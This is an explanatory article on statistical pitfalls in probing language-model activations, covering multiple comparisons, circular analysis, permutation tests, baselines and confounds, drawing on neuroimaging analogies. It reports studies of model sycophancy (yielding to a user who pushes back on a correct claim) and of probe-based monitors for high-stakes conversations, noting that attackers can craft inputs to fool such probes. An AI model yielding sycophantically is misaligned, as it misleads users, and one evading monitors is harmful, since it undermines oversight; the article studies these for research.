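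Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, about eight would pass by chance. Standard processing also averages each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like an active region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

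In a later journal article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many studies from 2008 had made such a correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 studies had made one, and in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, 15 of 25 had. All the major software packages offered it. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided the correction because it reduces statistical power and they might have lost their results.

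A researcher who tests each of 4,096 hidden units separately at p < 0.001 should likewise expect about four false positives.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Correcting for the number of tests limits how many false voxels are selected, but the winner's curse still inflates their scores if researchers measure them on the same data they used to select them. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) found this error in many published studies.

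"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) examines the correlations above 0.8 that studies often reported between brain activity and personality or emotion. Vul and colleagues estimated that errors in both measurements should keep the observed correlation below about 0.74 even if the underlying link were perfect. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their figures, and 53 replied. In 28 of the studies, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data.

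One of the surveyed studies had 13 participants. With so few, the best of 1,000 independent voxels would correlate at about 0.8 with a trait unrelated to any of them. Critics objected that the survey's figures implied an average inflation of only about 0.12, so many of the links would still be real but weaker than reported.

Also in 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this kind of error circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* lists other forms of it, such as removing outliers or dividing the data into subgroups by a criterion related to the outcome.

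Circular analysis can also inflate cross-validated accuracy. Suppose 100 items have random labels and activations with 4,096 independent entries. A researcher picks the 20 entries that best separate the labels across all 100 items, then cross-validates a probe on those 20. The probe will score about 90%, although its accuracy on new items is 50%. The researcher used the items in every test fold to choose the entries, so no fold was held out. Choosing the 20 entries afresh for each split, using only the training items, brings the average score back to 50%.

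### One dataset and 70 teams

A result can depend on arbitrary choices even when a researcher tries only one analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured this in 2020 by giving one fMRI dataset to 70 teams. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people making decisions under risk, and the teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity.

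No two teams used the same sequence of steps. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that between about 6% and 84% of teams answered yes, depending on the hypothesis. Where around a third answered yes, two readers who each saw only one team's paper could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found something similar in a language model. They searched GPT-2 small for the circuit, or sub-network, that lets it complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. They varied the sample of prompts, how they intervened on the network, and the rule for which connections to keep. Different combinations of these choices produced many different circuits, and no method gave consistently similar ones.

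### Keeping choices inside the training data

Nested cross-validation prevents the choice of layer, token or penalty from inflating the score. With 100 items and 640 versions of a probe, it works like this:

1. Set aside 20 items.
2. Compare all 640 versions by ordinary cross-validation on the other 80.
3. Train the best version on all 80 items and score it on the 20.
4. Repeat with a different 20 until every item has been in the test part once.

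On pure noise, the average score is 50% no matter how many versions the researcher compares. The selected layer may differ between rounds, so the score describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer. With five folds in step 2, the procedure takes about 16,000 short training runs, which is usually feasible for linear probes.

A nested score from 100 items still has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single run on pure noise can easily score 57%. A researcher can also bring the selection problem back by running the whole procedure for several behaviours or label definitions and reporting only the best result.

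*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) chose layers using only the training data for this reason. The paper studied Qwen3-8B's decision to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. One probe predicted which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or supplying data. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 29%, averaged over five shuffles.

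Those nine extra points are unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 60 test items, the average of five shuffles should have a standard error of about 2 points. Picking the best of 18 independent layers, roughly the number they probed, would give a score of about 29% on noise, but that would conflict with how they say they chose layers. Whatever the cause, 29% is the fairer benchmark. Before the model began to reason, the probe scored 51%, well above it. After the reasoning, the probe scored 34%, which is well above 20% but only slightly above 29%.

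### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A permutation test turns the comparison with shuffled labels into a p-value. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, repeats the analysis each time, and counts the number of shuffles, k, that score at least as high as the real labels. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

After each shuffle of the labels, the researcher has to repeat every step that used them. In the example with 20 selected entries, choosing the entries again for each shuffle would give shuffled scores of about 90%, the same as the score with the real labels, and expose the error. If the researcher chose the entries once and shuffled the labels afterwards, the shuffled scores would average about 50%, and the original 90% would wrongly look highly significant.

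If ten prompts built from the same template nearly always get the same label, shuffling labels item by item breaks up that pattern, and the shuffled scores vary too little. Exchanging labels between whole templates preserves the pattern.

A permutation test can rule out chance, including the luck of picking the best of many versions of the probe, but it can't rule out a confound. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the topic as well as their link to the behaviour, so a probe that only detects the topic will pass easily.

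Control tasks use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019 for probes that predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because many words occur in both the training and the test sentences, a flexible probe can score well by memorising each word's label. Selectivity, the score on the real labels minus the score on the control task, is small if the probe could have reached its real score by memorising.

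Simply randomising the training labels is a much weaker check. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short texts. When they randomised the labels or the inputs during training, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. They concluded that the probes weren't learning the concepts on their own. But random training labels contain no information about the test labels, so even a probe that could learn the concept on its own would score about 50% on a balanced test set.

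In another, more informative check, their ambition probe had only 40 weights and was still right at least 75% of the time on three layers of Llama-3-8B. A probe that small has much less room to memorise thousands of training texts.

For prompts written from templates, a researcher could adapt Hewitt and Liang's method by giving each template a random label and testing the probe on new prompts from the same templates. A high score would show that the probe can recognise templates and could have predicted the real behaviour that way.

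### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaced the weights of the language model BERT with random numbers, so that the network had learned nothing. It then ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected), and a simple probe scored above chance in cross-validation.

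The individual correlations are weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them, as it did for the salmon. If the probe's score holds up with more data, it needs another explanation. Random weights mix up the words of a review without erasing them, so a sentence with "superb" in it still produces different activations from one with "dull". A probe can learn this difference, which comes from the text, even though the network never learned what either word means.

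The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error, when a finding depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from uncorrected tests.
- Misspecification, when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a linear probe faces a pattern that isn't linear.
- Non-identifiability, when several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, for example when a probe decodes a property and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

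The example of the randomly initialised BERT involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem, because measuring the uncertainty better doesn't solve it.

To deal with mismatched claims, the paper proposes a test that works like a permutation test but uses randomised networks instead of shuffled labels. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each random network and counts how many of these probes score as well as the one trained on the real model. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05.

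The paper compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 random networks on each of three tasks. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that training added nothing. For parts of speech, using 500 sentences, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

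The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The word vectors explained about 45% of the variance in location on their own, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but random networks vary so little on this task that even a modest gain can be that many standard deviations.

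A network with random weights produces gibberish, so it has no meaningful refusals or mistakes to predict. To use the test on behaviour, a researcher has to keep the trained model's labels and replace only its activations with those of the random network. The score then measures how well a random mixture of the prompt's words predicts what the trained model does, so the test is similar to the baselines that use only the text.

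The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as an alternative that takes little compute. That comparison is useless for a linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights, because rotating every activation in the same way and retraining the probe leaves its predictions unchanged.

### 42 derailed replies among 100

*From Behavior to Mechanism*, the study with 8,192 inputs and only 100 items, used several of these safeguards. Its prompts made requests mildly at odds with common values, such as asking for the wrong tone in an ordinary situation. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct "derailed" on 42 of them, meaning it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Five other language models assigned the labels by majority vote. The study recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, at every fourth one of the model's 80 layers.

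Each probe trained on about 80 items, so by Cover's result it could fit any labels. The study therefore reported only held-out scores, as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes. The score was 63% at the earliest layer, 74% at layer 20 and between 83% and 87% from layer 36 onwards. From layer 16 onwards, the score was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles (p ≈ 0.005).

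The nested cross-validation chose the penalty but not the layer, so the top score of 86.6% is the best of 20 layers on the same items. Picking the best layer can't explain a score that high, because the best of 20 independent layers would average only about 59% on pure noise. The shuffles also tested each layer separately. Multiplying the smallest possible p-value by 20 layers gives 0.10, so 200 shuffles are too few for a correction this strict. Scoring every layer on each shuffle and keeping the best score would avoid the problem. The top score would almost certainly still be significant, since 86.6% is about seven standard errors above chance.

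An intervention gives separate evidence that the signal is real. The study took the difference between the average activations of derailed items and the rest in one half of the data, then removed that direction from the activations while the model answered the other half. Derailments fell from 21 of 50 to 9. With the halves swapped, they fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailments, respectively. The study chose the layer for this direction after seeing the scores on all 100 items, but this probably mattered little because many layers scored about equally well.

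The directions from the two halves were also similar, with a cosine of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The study compared this with 0.01 for random directions. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of dimensions. With effectively 50 dimensions, the cosine between two chance directions would typically be about 0.14 in size, still far below 0.82.

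Directions from a penalised regression predicted the held-out items about as well as those from the difference of averages, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 compared with 0.89 and 0.96. But the regression's two directions had a cosine of only 0.29. Similar predictions can therefore come from quite different weights (non-identifiability), and a good score from 50 training items doesn't show which direction the model uses.

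The safeguards show that the activations predict derailment on prompts of this kind, but the accuracy is uncertain with only 100 items. Even if the score came from an independent test set, the 95% interval around 86.6% would run from about 80% to 93%. Cross-validation adds some further error.

The size of the model's own contribution is even less certain. As a control, the study trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a much smaller model that hadn't written any of the replies. That probe scored 72%, probably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and any competent model represents the ambiguity. The probe on the larger model's best layer scored about 14 points higher. If the two probes made their errors independently, the 95% interval for that gap would be about 3 to 25 points. If we instead use the lowest score among the later layers, 83%, the gap is 11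 points and the interval is about −1 to 23.

Comparing the two probes item by item might narrow these intervals, but reliably detecting a 10-point gap would still take about 155 items if the probes disagree on 20% of them. The gap could also exist because the larger model processes the prompt in more detail, as the study acknowledges. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show whether the gap comes from that or from an early decision about how to reply.

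## What simpler predictors must a probe beat?

*From Behavior to Mechanism* used a smaller model that hadn't written the replies as a baseline for the probe. Researchers can choose from many baselines, and each tests a different claim about the activations. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of how much information they use.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a probe shows by beating it |
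|---|---|---|
| Majority class | how common each label is | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Length and other simple features | number of words, a year, the topic | The probe detects more than these features |
| Word counts | which words occur | The probe detects more than vocabulary |
| Text embeddings | another network's summary of the text | The probe detects more than the general meaning of the text |
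| Output confidence | the model's own token probabilities | The activations reveal more than the model's output does |
| Another language model | the whole text, plus general knowledge | The activations reveal something a capable reader would miss |

A baseline near the top of the table can still be hard to beat. On maths questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues got a higher AUROC from length alone than from a linear probe.

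A probe should at least beat always guessing the most common class. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. On those 549 questions, always guessing "wrong answer" is right 73.2% of the time, so a probe with 80% accuracy would be only 6.8 points better. AUROC avoids this problem because a constant guess scores 0.5 however common each class is.

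Kazei also trained a probe to tell whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but classifiers using only simple features of the question reached 94–95%. Nearly every question about recent events names a year, so a classifier can do almost as well without the activations.

### Word counts

The usual way to predict from words alone is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives each word in a text the weight

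(number of times the word occurs in the text) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 replies, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of zero. A word that occurs in only 50 has a weight of 3.0 each time it appears. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these weights, without using word order.

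Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared this baseline with probes that detect sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who disagrees. In each conversation, an assistant corrects a false claim or disagrees with an opinion, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it. For each model and type of claim, the researchers kept 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't, with the same average length in both groups.

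| AUROC | Probe | Word counts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual claims | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama, factual claims | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Each test set had only 100 items, and the scores are averages over five random splits. If the splits were independent, the standard error of each gap would be 0.01 to 0.02, ignoring any reduction from testing both predictors on the same items. Only the gap of 0.08 is clearly larger than its standard error.

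Word counts do so well partly because the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the reply. By then, a model that gives in has often written something like "You are absolutely right". These probes therefore detect sycophancy after it has happened. To predict it, a researcher would record the activations at the end of the user's objection and give the baseline only the conversation up to that point.

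The study's main result is that Gemma's factual sycophancy probe still had an AUROC of 0.91 when tested on opinions, while Llama's fell to 0.61. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two types of sycophancy similarly and Llama doesn't. But Llama may use different words when it gives in on facts and on opinions, and the word-count baseline was only trained and tested on the same type. Their steering experiment is better evidence. Adding the opinion direction to Llama's activations while it wrote changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 points, while adding the factual direction changed it by only 19.

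### Text embeddings and misleading wording

Word counts treat "book a flight" and "reserve a plane ticket" as almost unrelated. Text embeddings avoid this by using a separate network to map texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. If a probe can't beat a classifier trained on embeddings, its success may come from information that the separate network can also extract from the text.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of baseline. They trained probes to recognise whether a user's query requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic, and whether it requires an action such as making a booking. These three yes-or-no properties give eight classes, and a prediction counted as correct only if all three were right. The probes read four models' activations at the last token of the prompt and trained on the same 1,600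 queries as the baselines.

The researchers then tested all the predictors on 920 ordinary queries and on 220 with misleading wording. One misleading query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the query already contains the answer.

| All three properties right | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
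|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's lead over the best text baseline grew from 8 points to 22. With 220 queries, the standard error of the 22-point lead is under 5 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the probe's accuracy fell by 34 points, so it must have relied partly on wording.

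Choo and colleagues also gave the four models a description and four examples, then asked them to classify the ordinary queries themselves. The models got all three properties right only 54–69% of the time. The researchers describe the requirements as present in the activations but not reliably expressed. However, the probes learned from 1,600 labelled queries, so some of the gap between the probes and the prompted models probably comes from the difference in training.

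The labels also describe the query, not the model's behaviour. The study shows that probes can do more than match words, but doesn't test whether they could predict which tool a model will use.

### The model's own confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the answer it chooses measures its confidence. Using this probability as a baseline requires no activations and often no training. Mishra and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, entropy, and their probe did not clearly beat it.

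*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations predict correct answers better than confidence does. The researchers put 1,000 four-option factual questions to Gemma 3 27B and recorded its activations just before it answered. Probes on the best layer had no visible advantage. They reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence, which the researchers had rescaled to match how often the model was right. If the model was right about half the time, each figure has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.035, so the difference could easily be chance.

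A linear probe can predict less well than the model's confidence, even though the model computes that confidence from the same activations the probe reads. Confidence in the chosen option is the largest of four probabilities, and a linear probe can't compute a maximum. The probe also has to estimate 5,376 weights from about 800 training questions.

The researchers then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round also predicted these choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (a useless predictor scores 0). The question's difficulty scored 0.019 and its text embedding 0.017.

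Kazei trained probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The four baselines used the question's words, its subject area, its expected difficulty and simple features such as its length. The probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, where the gain was within the noise.

None of the four baselines used the model's output. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's weights point towards tokens for "as". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, all the refusals and three of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal word. Predicting refusals from the first token alone would therefore have had a balanced accuracy of 95% on that sample, while the probe scored 87.4% on the full set. This comparison is rough, because the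 sample is small and all its wrong answers concern recent events, but generating one token and checking it might replace this probe.

In predicting whether answers were correct, Qwen's probe beat the best text baseline by only 2.4 points. Kazei suggests this is because correctness depends partly on facts outside the model, whereas refusing is a decision the model makes, so its activations must reflect it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the text baselines by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of trivia questions.

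Activations can also predict a model's behaviour much better than output probabilities do. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in words such as "almost certain". Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in these ratings, while activations from the token right after the answer explained 38%.

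### Another language model as the reader

The hardest baseline to beat in the table is a capable language model that reads the text and makes the prediction. McKenzie and colleagues compared such models with their probes for detecting high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm. They tested both on six datasets, mostly written by people.

A word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate on the synthetic training conversations, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. The researchers removed the conversations containing the most revealing words. On the six test datasets, a TF-IDF classifier did far worse than the probe. Testing on more of the synthetic data might not have revealed this difference, because the telltale words would have helped the classifier there too.

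The best probes, which used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, beat language models with about 1 billion parameters, whether those models were only prompted or also fine-tuned for the task. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probes, while a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse, possibly because its training settings were poorly chosen.

The paper gives two AUROCs for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970, both higher than the probe's 0.916. For the prompted Llama-3.1-8B it gives 0.877 and 0.916, one below and one above the 0.887 of a probe on that model, so it's unclear whether prompting or probing works better for the smaller model. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

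When McKenzie and colleagues added conversations from the test settings to the probe's training data, the probe overtook the prompted 70B model. They didn't give the fine-tuned models the same extra data, so this result doesn't show that probes make better use of it than fine-tuned models do.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the baseline for tools that describe activations in words. Its automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30.

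Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Claims count as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

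- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary text
- a sparse autoencoder, with a short description of each feature

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either of the two target models. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The tools affected individual predictions, but the cases where they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information offset the cases where they helped. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

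The result doesn't show that the activations lack the information. None of the tools is a probe trained on labelled examples for the question being asked. The behaviours were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviours that others had deliberately trained into models. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the case studies in those reports don't compare the tools with reading the transcript alone, so it's generally unclear how much evidence the tools added.

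### What activations add to a baseline

If a developer can use only one predictor, comparing the probe's score with the baseline's shows which is better. But developers can often use both. They then need to know how much the activations improve the prediction once the baseline's information is already in use. This is the added value:

added value = score(baseline and activations together) − score(baseline alone)

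Researchers fit the baseline, the activations and the two together on the same training items, and score all three on the same test items.

A probe can lose to a baseline and still add something. Suppose both scores follow bell curves with equal spread in the two classes. The class averages are d₁ = 1.0 standard deviations apart for the baseline and d₂ = 0.7 for the probe, which gives AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.69. The best weighted sum of the two scores separates the classes by D, where

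D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2rd₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the two scores among items of the same class. If r = 0, D is 1.22 and the probe raises the AUROC by 0.05, to 0.81. If r = 0.7, D is exactly 1.0 and the probe adds nothing. The probe's own AUROC is 0.69 in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the probe adds anything.

In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much each predictor added using R², the share of variance explained. Gemma's activations explained 39% of the variance in the confidence it stated in words. Adding the activations to calibrated confidence raised R² by 27 percentage points, which implies that calibrated confidence alone explained about 12%. Adding calibrated confidence to the activations raised R² by less than 0.3 points. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information that calibrated confidence gave about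 stated confidence, and much more, although Gemma's activations were no better than confidence at predicting correct answers.

If a regression combines one baseline confidence score with 4,096 activation entries, the penalty on large weights may shrink the confidence score's weight too much, and the combined predictor can do worse than the baseline alone. A safer method is to turn the activations into a single probe score first, then combine that score with the baseline in a small regression. The probe scores used to fit this regression must come from items the probe didn't train on. Otherwise, the regression will give the probe score too much weight.

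Kantamneni and colleagues used a related test to check whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. For each of their 113 datasets, they trained several kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with sparse-autoencoder probes included. With plenty of balanced training data, a sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Including these probes didn't help with few training items or unbalanced classes either.

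Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression when the training data was mislabelled and when the test data differed from the training data, because the validation data would have been misleading in these cases. Logistic regression did better on average in both. They also warn that choosing among many sparse autoencoders by test score could have made the autoencoders appear to beat the ordinary probes.

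### How a gain of zero can look positive

If the activations add nothing, estimates of their added value will still vary around zero by chance, and about half will be negative. Replacing the negative estimates with zero, on the grounds that extra information shouldn't make a prediction worse, makes the average too high because it removes errors in only one direction. If the true value is zero and the errors are normally distributed, the bias is 0.4 times the standard error.

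| True added value | Standard error | Average estimate after replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.051 |

The bias is largest when the activations add little and the test set is small. Averaging over more behaviours or models doesn't remove it. If 20 behaviours each have a true added value of zero and a standard error of 0.03, the average estimate will still be about 0.012, and readers will see no negative results that might alert them to the bias.

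Replacing negative estimates with zero within each fold of a cross-validation is worse. With five folds, each fold's standard error is about √5 times as large (0.067 instead of 0.03), which raises the bias to about 0.027. Researchers should leave negative estimates as they are. Kazei, for example, reports a margin of −2.5 points for predicting whether a model answers obscure questions correctly.

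A spurious gain can also come from testing a probe on every layer and comparing the best one with a single baseline. Suppose the probes on 29 layers and the baseline all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the test set has 549 items. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If any two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best probe will beat the baseline by about 1.7 points on average. With 100 test items, the average lead is 3.9 points.

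Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. If the baselines' scores are equally correlated, this reduces the lead expected by chance on 549 items to about 0.8 points. When Kazei shuffled the labels to see what margins arise by chance, the results also suggested that a margin of around 1 point isn't evidence of a real difference. Choosing the layer on separate validation items, as Choo and colleagues did, removes the advantage of picking the best layer.

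### Brain scans against age, sex and education

Brain-imaging studies that predict cognitive scores also need baselines. A questionnaire can record a person's age, sex and education in a minute and costs far less than a scan. All three are related to cognitive test scores, and Schulz and colleagues found that at least age and sex can be predicted from scans. A model trained to predict cognitive scores from scans can therefore succeed partly by estimating age.

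Suppose predictions from the questionnaire correlate at 0.4 with a test score, predictions from the scan correlate at 0.3 with it, and the two sets of predictions correlate at 0.5 with each other. The scan alone explains 9% of the variance in the score. The questionnaire alone explains 16%, and the best combination of both explains 17.3%, so the scan adds only 1.3 points to the questionnaire. If the two sets of predictions were uncorrelated, the scan would add all 9 points.

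A brain scan can measure something relevant even if it adds little to the baseline's predictions. People who do well on cognitive tests tend to stay in education longer, so education is partly a result of the ability being predicted. Including education in the baseline can therefore hide some of the relation between the brain and that ability. Output confidence raises the same problem for language models, because the model computes it from the activations. If adding a probe to confidence doesn't improve predictions, the probe has little extra use as a warning system, but the activations may still contain information about the behaviour.

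### When matching the baseline is enough

A probe that only matches a baseline may still be worth using if, compared with that baseline, it uses less compute, gives an earlier warning or is harder to fool.

Probes most clearly save computation when compared with other language models. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Llama-3.1-8B needs 16 billion, about a million times as many. This assumes that the monitored model is already running, so getting its activations takes no extra computation. They also found that sending only the 40% of conversations with the least certain probe scores to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as running that model on all of them. But a probe has no such advantage over word counts or output confidence, which also take very little computation.

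A probe gives an earlier warning only if it uses activations from before the behaviour, as Ashok and May's probes did. For a long answer, a probe on the prompt has this advantage over the average token probability, which isn't available until the model has finished. On multiple-choice questions it doesn't, because the model's confidence is available at the same token as the activations. The sycophancy probes worked only after the reply, when the reply's text was available too.

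The misleading queries of Choo and colleagues are good evidence that probes can be harder to fool than word counts. But the high-stakes probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and its prediction changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also misclassified some requests that described harmful acts in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering". McKenzie and colleagues add that attackers can design inputs to fool a probe, though this often requires access to the model's weights.

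## Is the probe reading the behaviour or something that goes with it?

Suppose a model receives 500 medical prompts and 500 on other topics. It refuses 400 of the medical prompts and 100 of the others. A probe that detects only the topic predicts a refusal for every medical prompt and an answer for every other prompt. It is right about 400 prompts in each group, so its accuracy is 80% and its AUROC is 0.80.

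The probe gives all prompts on the same topic the same score. It can't separate the 100 medical prompts the model will answer from the other medical prompts, so its AUROC on medical prompts is 0.5. A developer who used it in a medical app would get an alarm on every prompt.

Topic is a confound here. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that correlates with the target, affects the recorded data, and isn't what the researcher wants to study. Whether a variable is a confound therefore depends on the researcher's aim. For someone who only wants to predict refusals on the same mix of prompts, topic is useful information. It becomes a problem when the mix changes, or when a researcher claims the probe detects the model's decision to refuse.

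| Confound | How it can stand in for the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Topic | The model refuses medical prompts more often than others |
| Template | Prompts built from one sentence pattern nearly all get the same label |
| Length | The model fails more often on long questions |
| Difficulty | The probe recognises hard questions, whatever happens in a particular attempt |
| Source dataset | All harmful prompts come from one collection and all harmless ones from another |
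| Visible answer | The text behind the activations already contains the answer |

### Why more items don't help

The 95% interval around the topic probe's accuracy runs from 77.5% to 82.5% with 1,000 test prompts, and from 79.8% to 80.2% with 100,000. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading score. More training items may let the probe learn a real signal as well, but training on them won't penalise it for using the topic.

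Large samples also make weak confounds look like findings. Suppose refused prompts are slightly longer than the rest, and a probe that detects only length is right 52% of the time. With 100 test items, the standard error is 5 points, so chance could easily explain the result. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the score is four standard errors above chance. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Confound-leakage* that big datasets increase the risk of confounded models.

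### Head motion and reaction times

Patients tend to move more in a brain scanner than healthy volunteers, and movement changes the images, so a classifier can appear to diagnose a disease when it only detects movement. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* checked for this problem in classifiers that identified what a person was perceiving. Removing the part of the classifiers' output that varied with head motion lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. Classifiers trained on white matter and cerebrospinal fluid, which should contain less of the relevant signal, generally did poorly.

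*Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that decoding can pick up confounds that older methods remove. Suppose 20 volunteers switch between two rules in a brain scanner. Ten find rule A harder and ten find rule B harder. The older method subtracts each person's activity under rule B from their activity under rule A, then averages the differences across the group. The effects of difficulty have opposite signs in the two halves of the group, so they cancel.

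A decoding study trains a separate classifier for each person. Each classifier can use difficulty to tell the rules apart, whichever rule that person finds harder. If each reaches 60% accuracy this way, the group average is also 60%. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) point out in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* that accuracy doesn't show which rule was harder, so opposite effects in different people can't cancel in the average. In Todd and colleagues' data, the confound was reaction time.

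Averaging probe scores over several language models has the same weakness. If different prompts are hard for different models, difficulty may be balanced across the group, but each model's probe can still use it.

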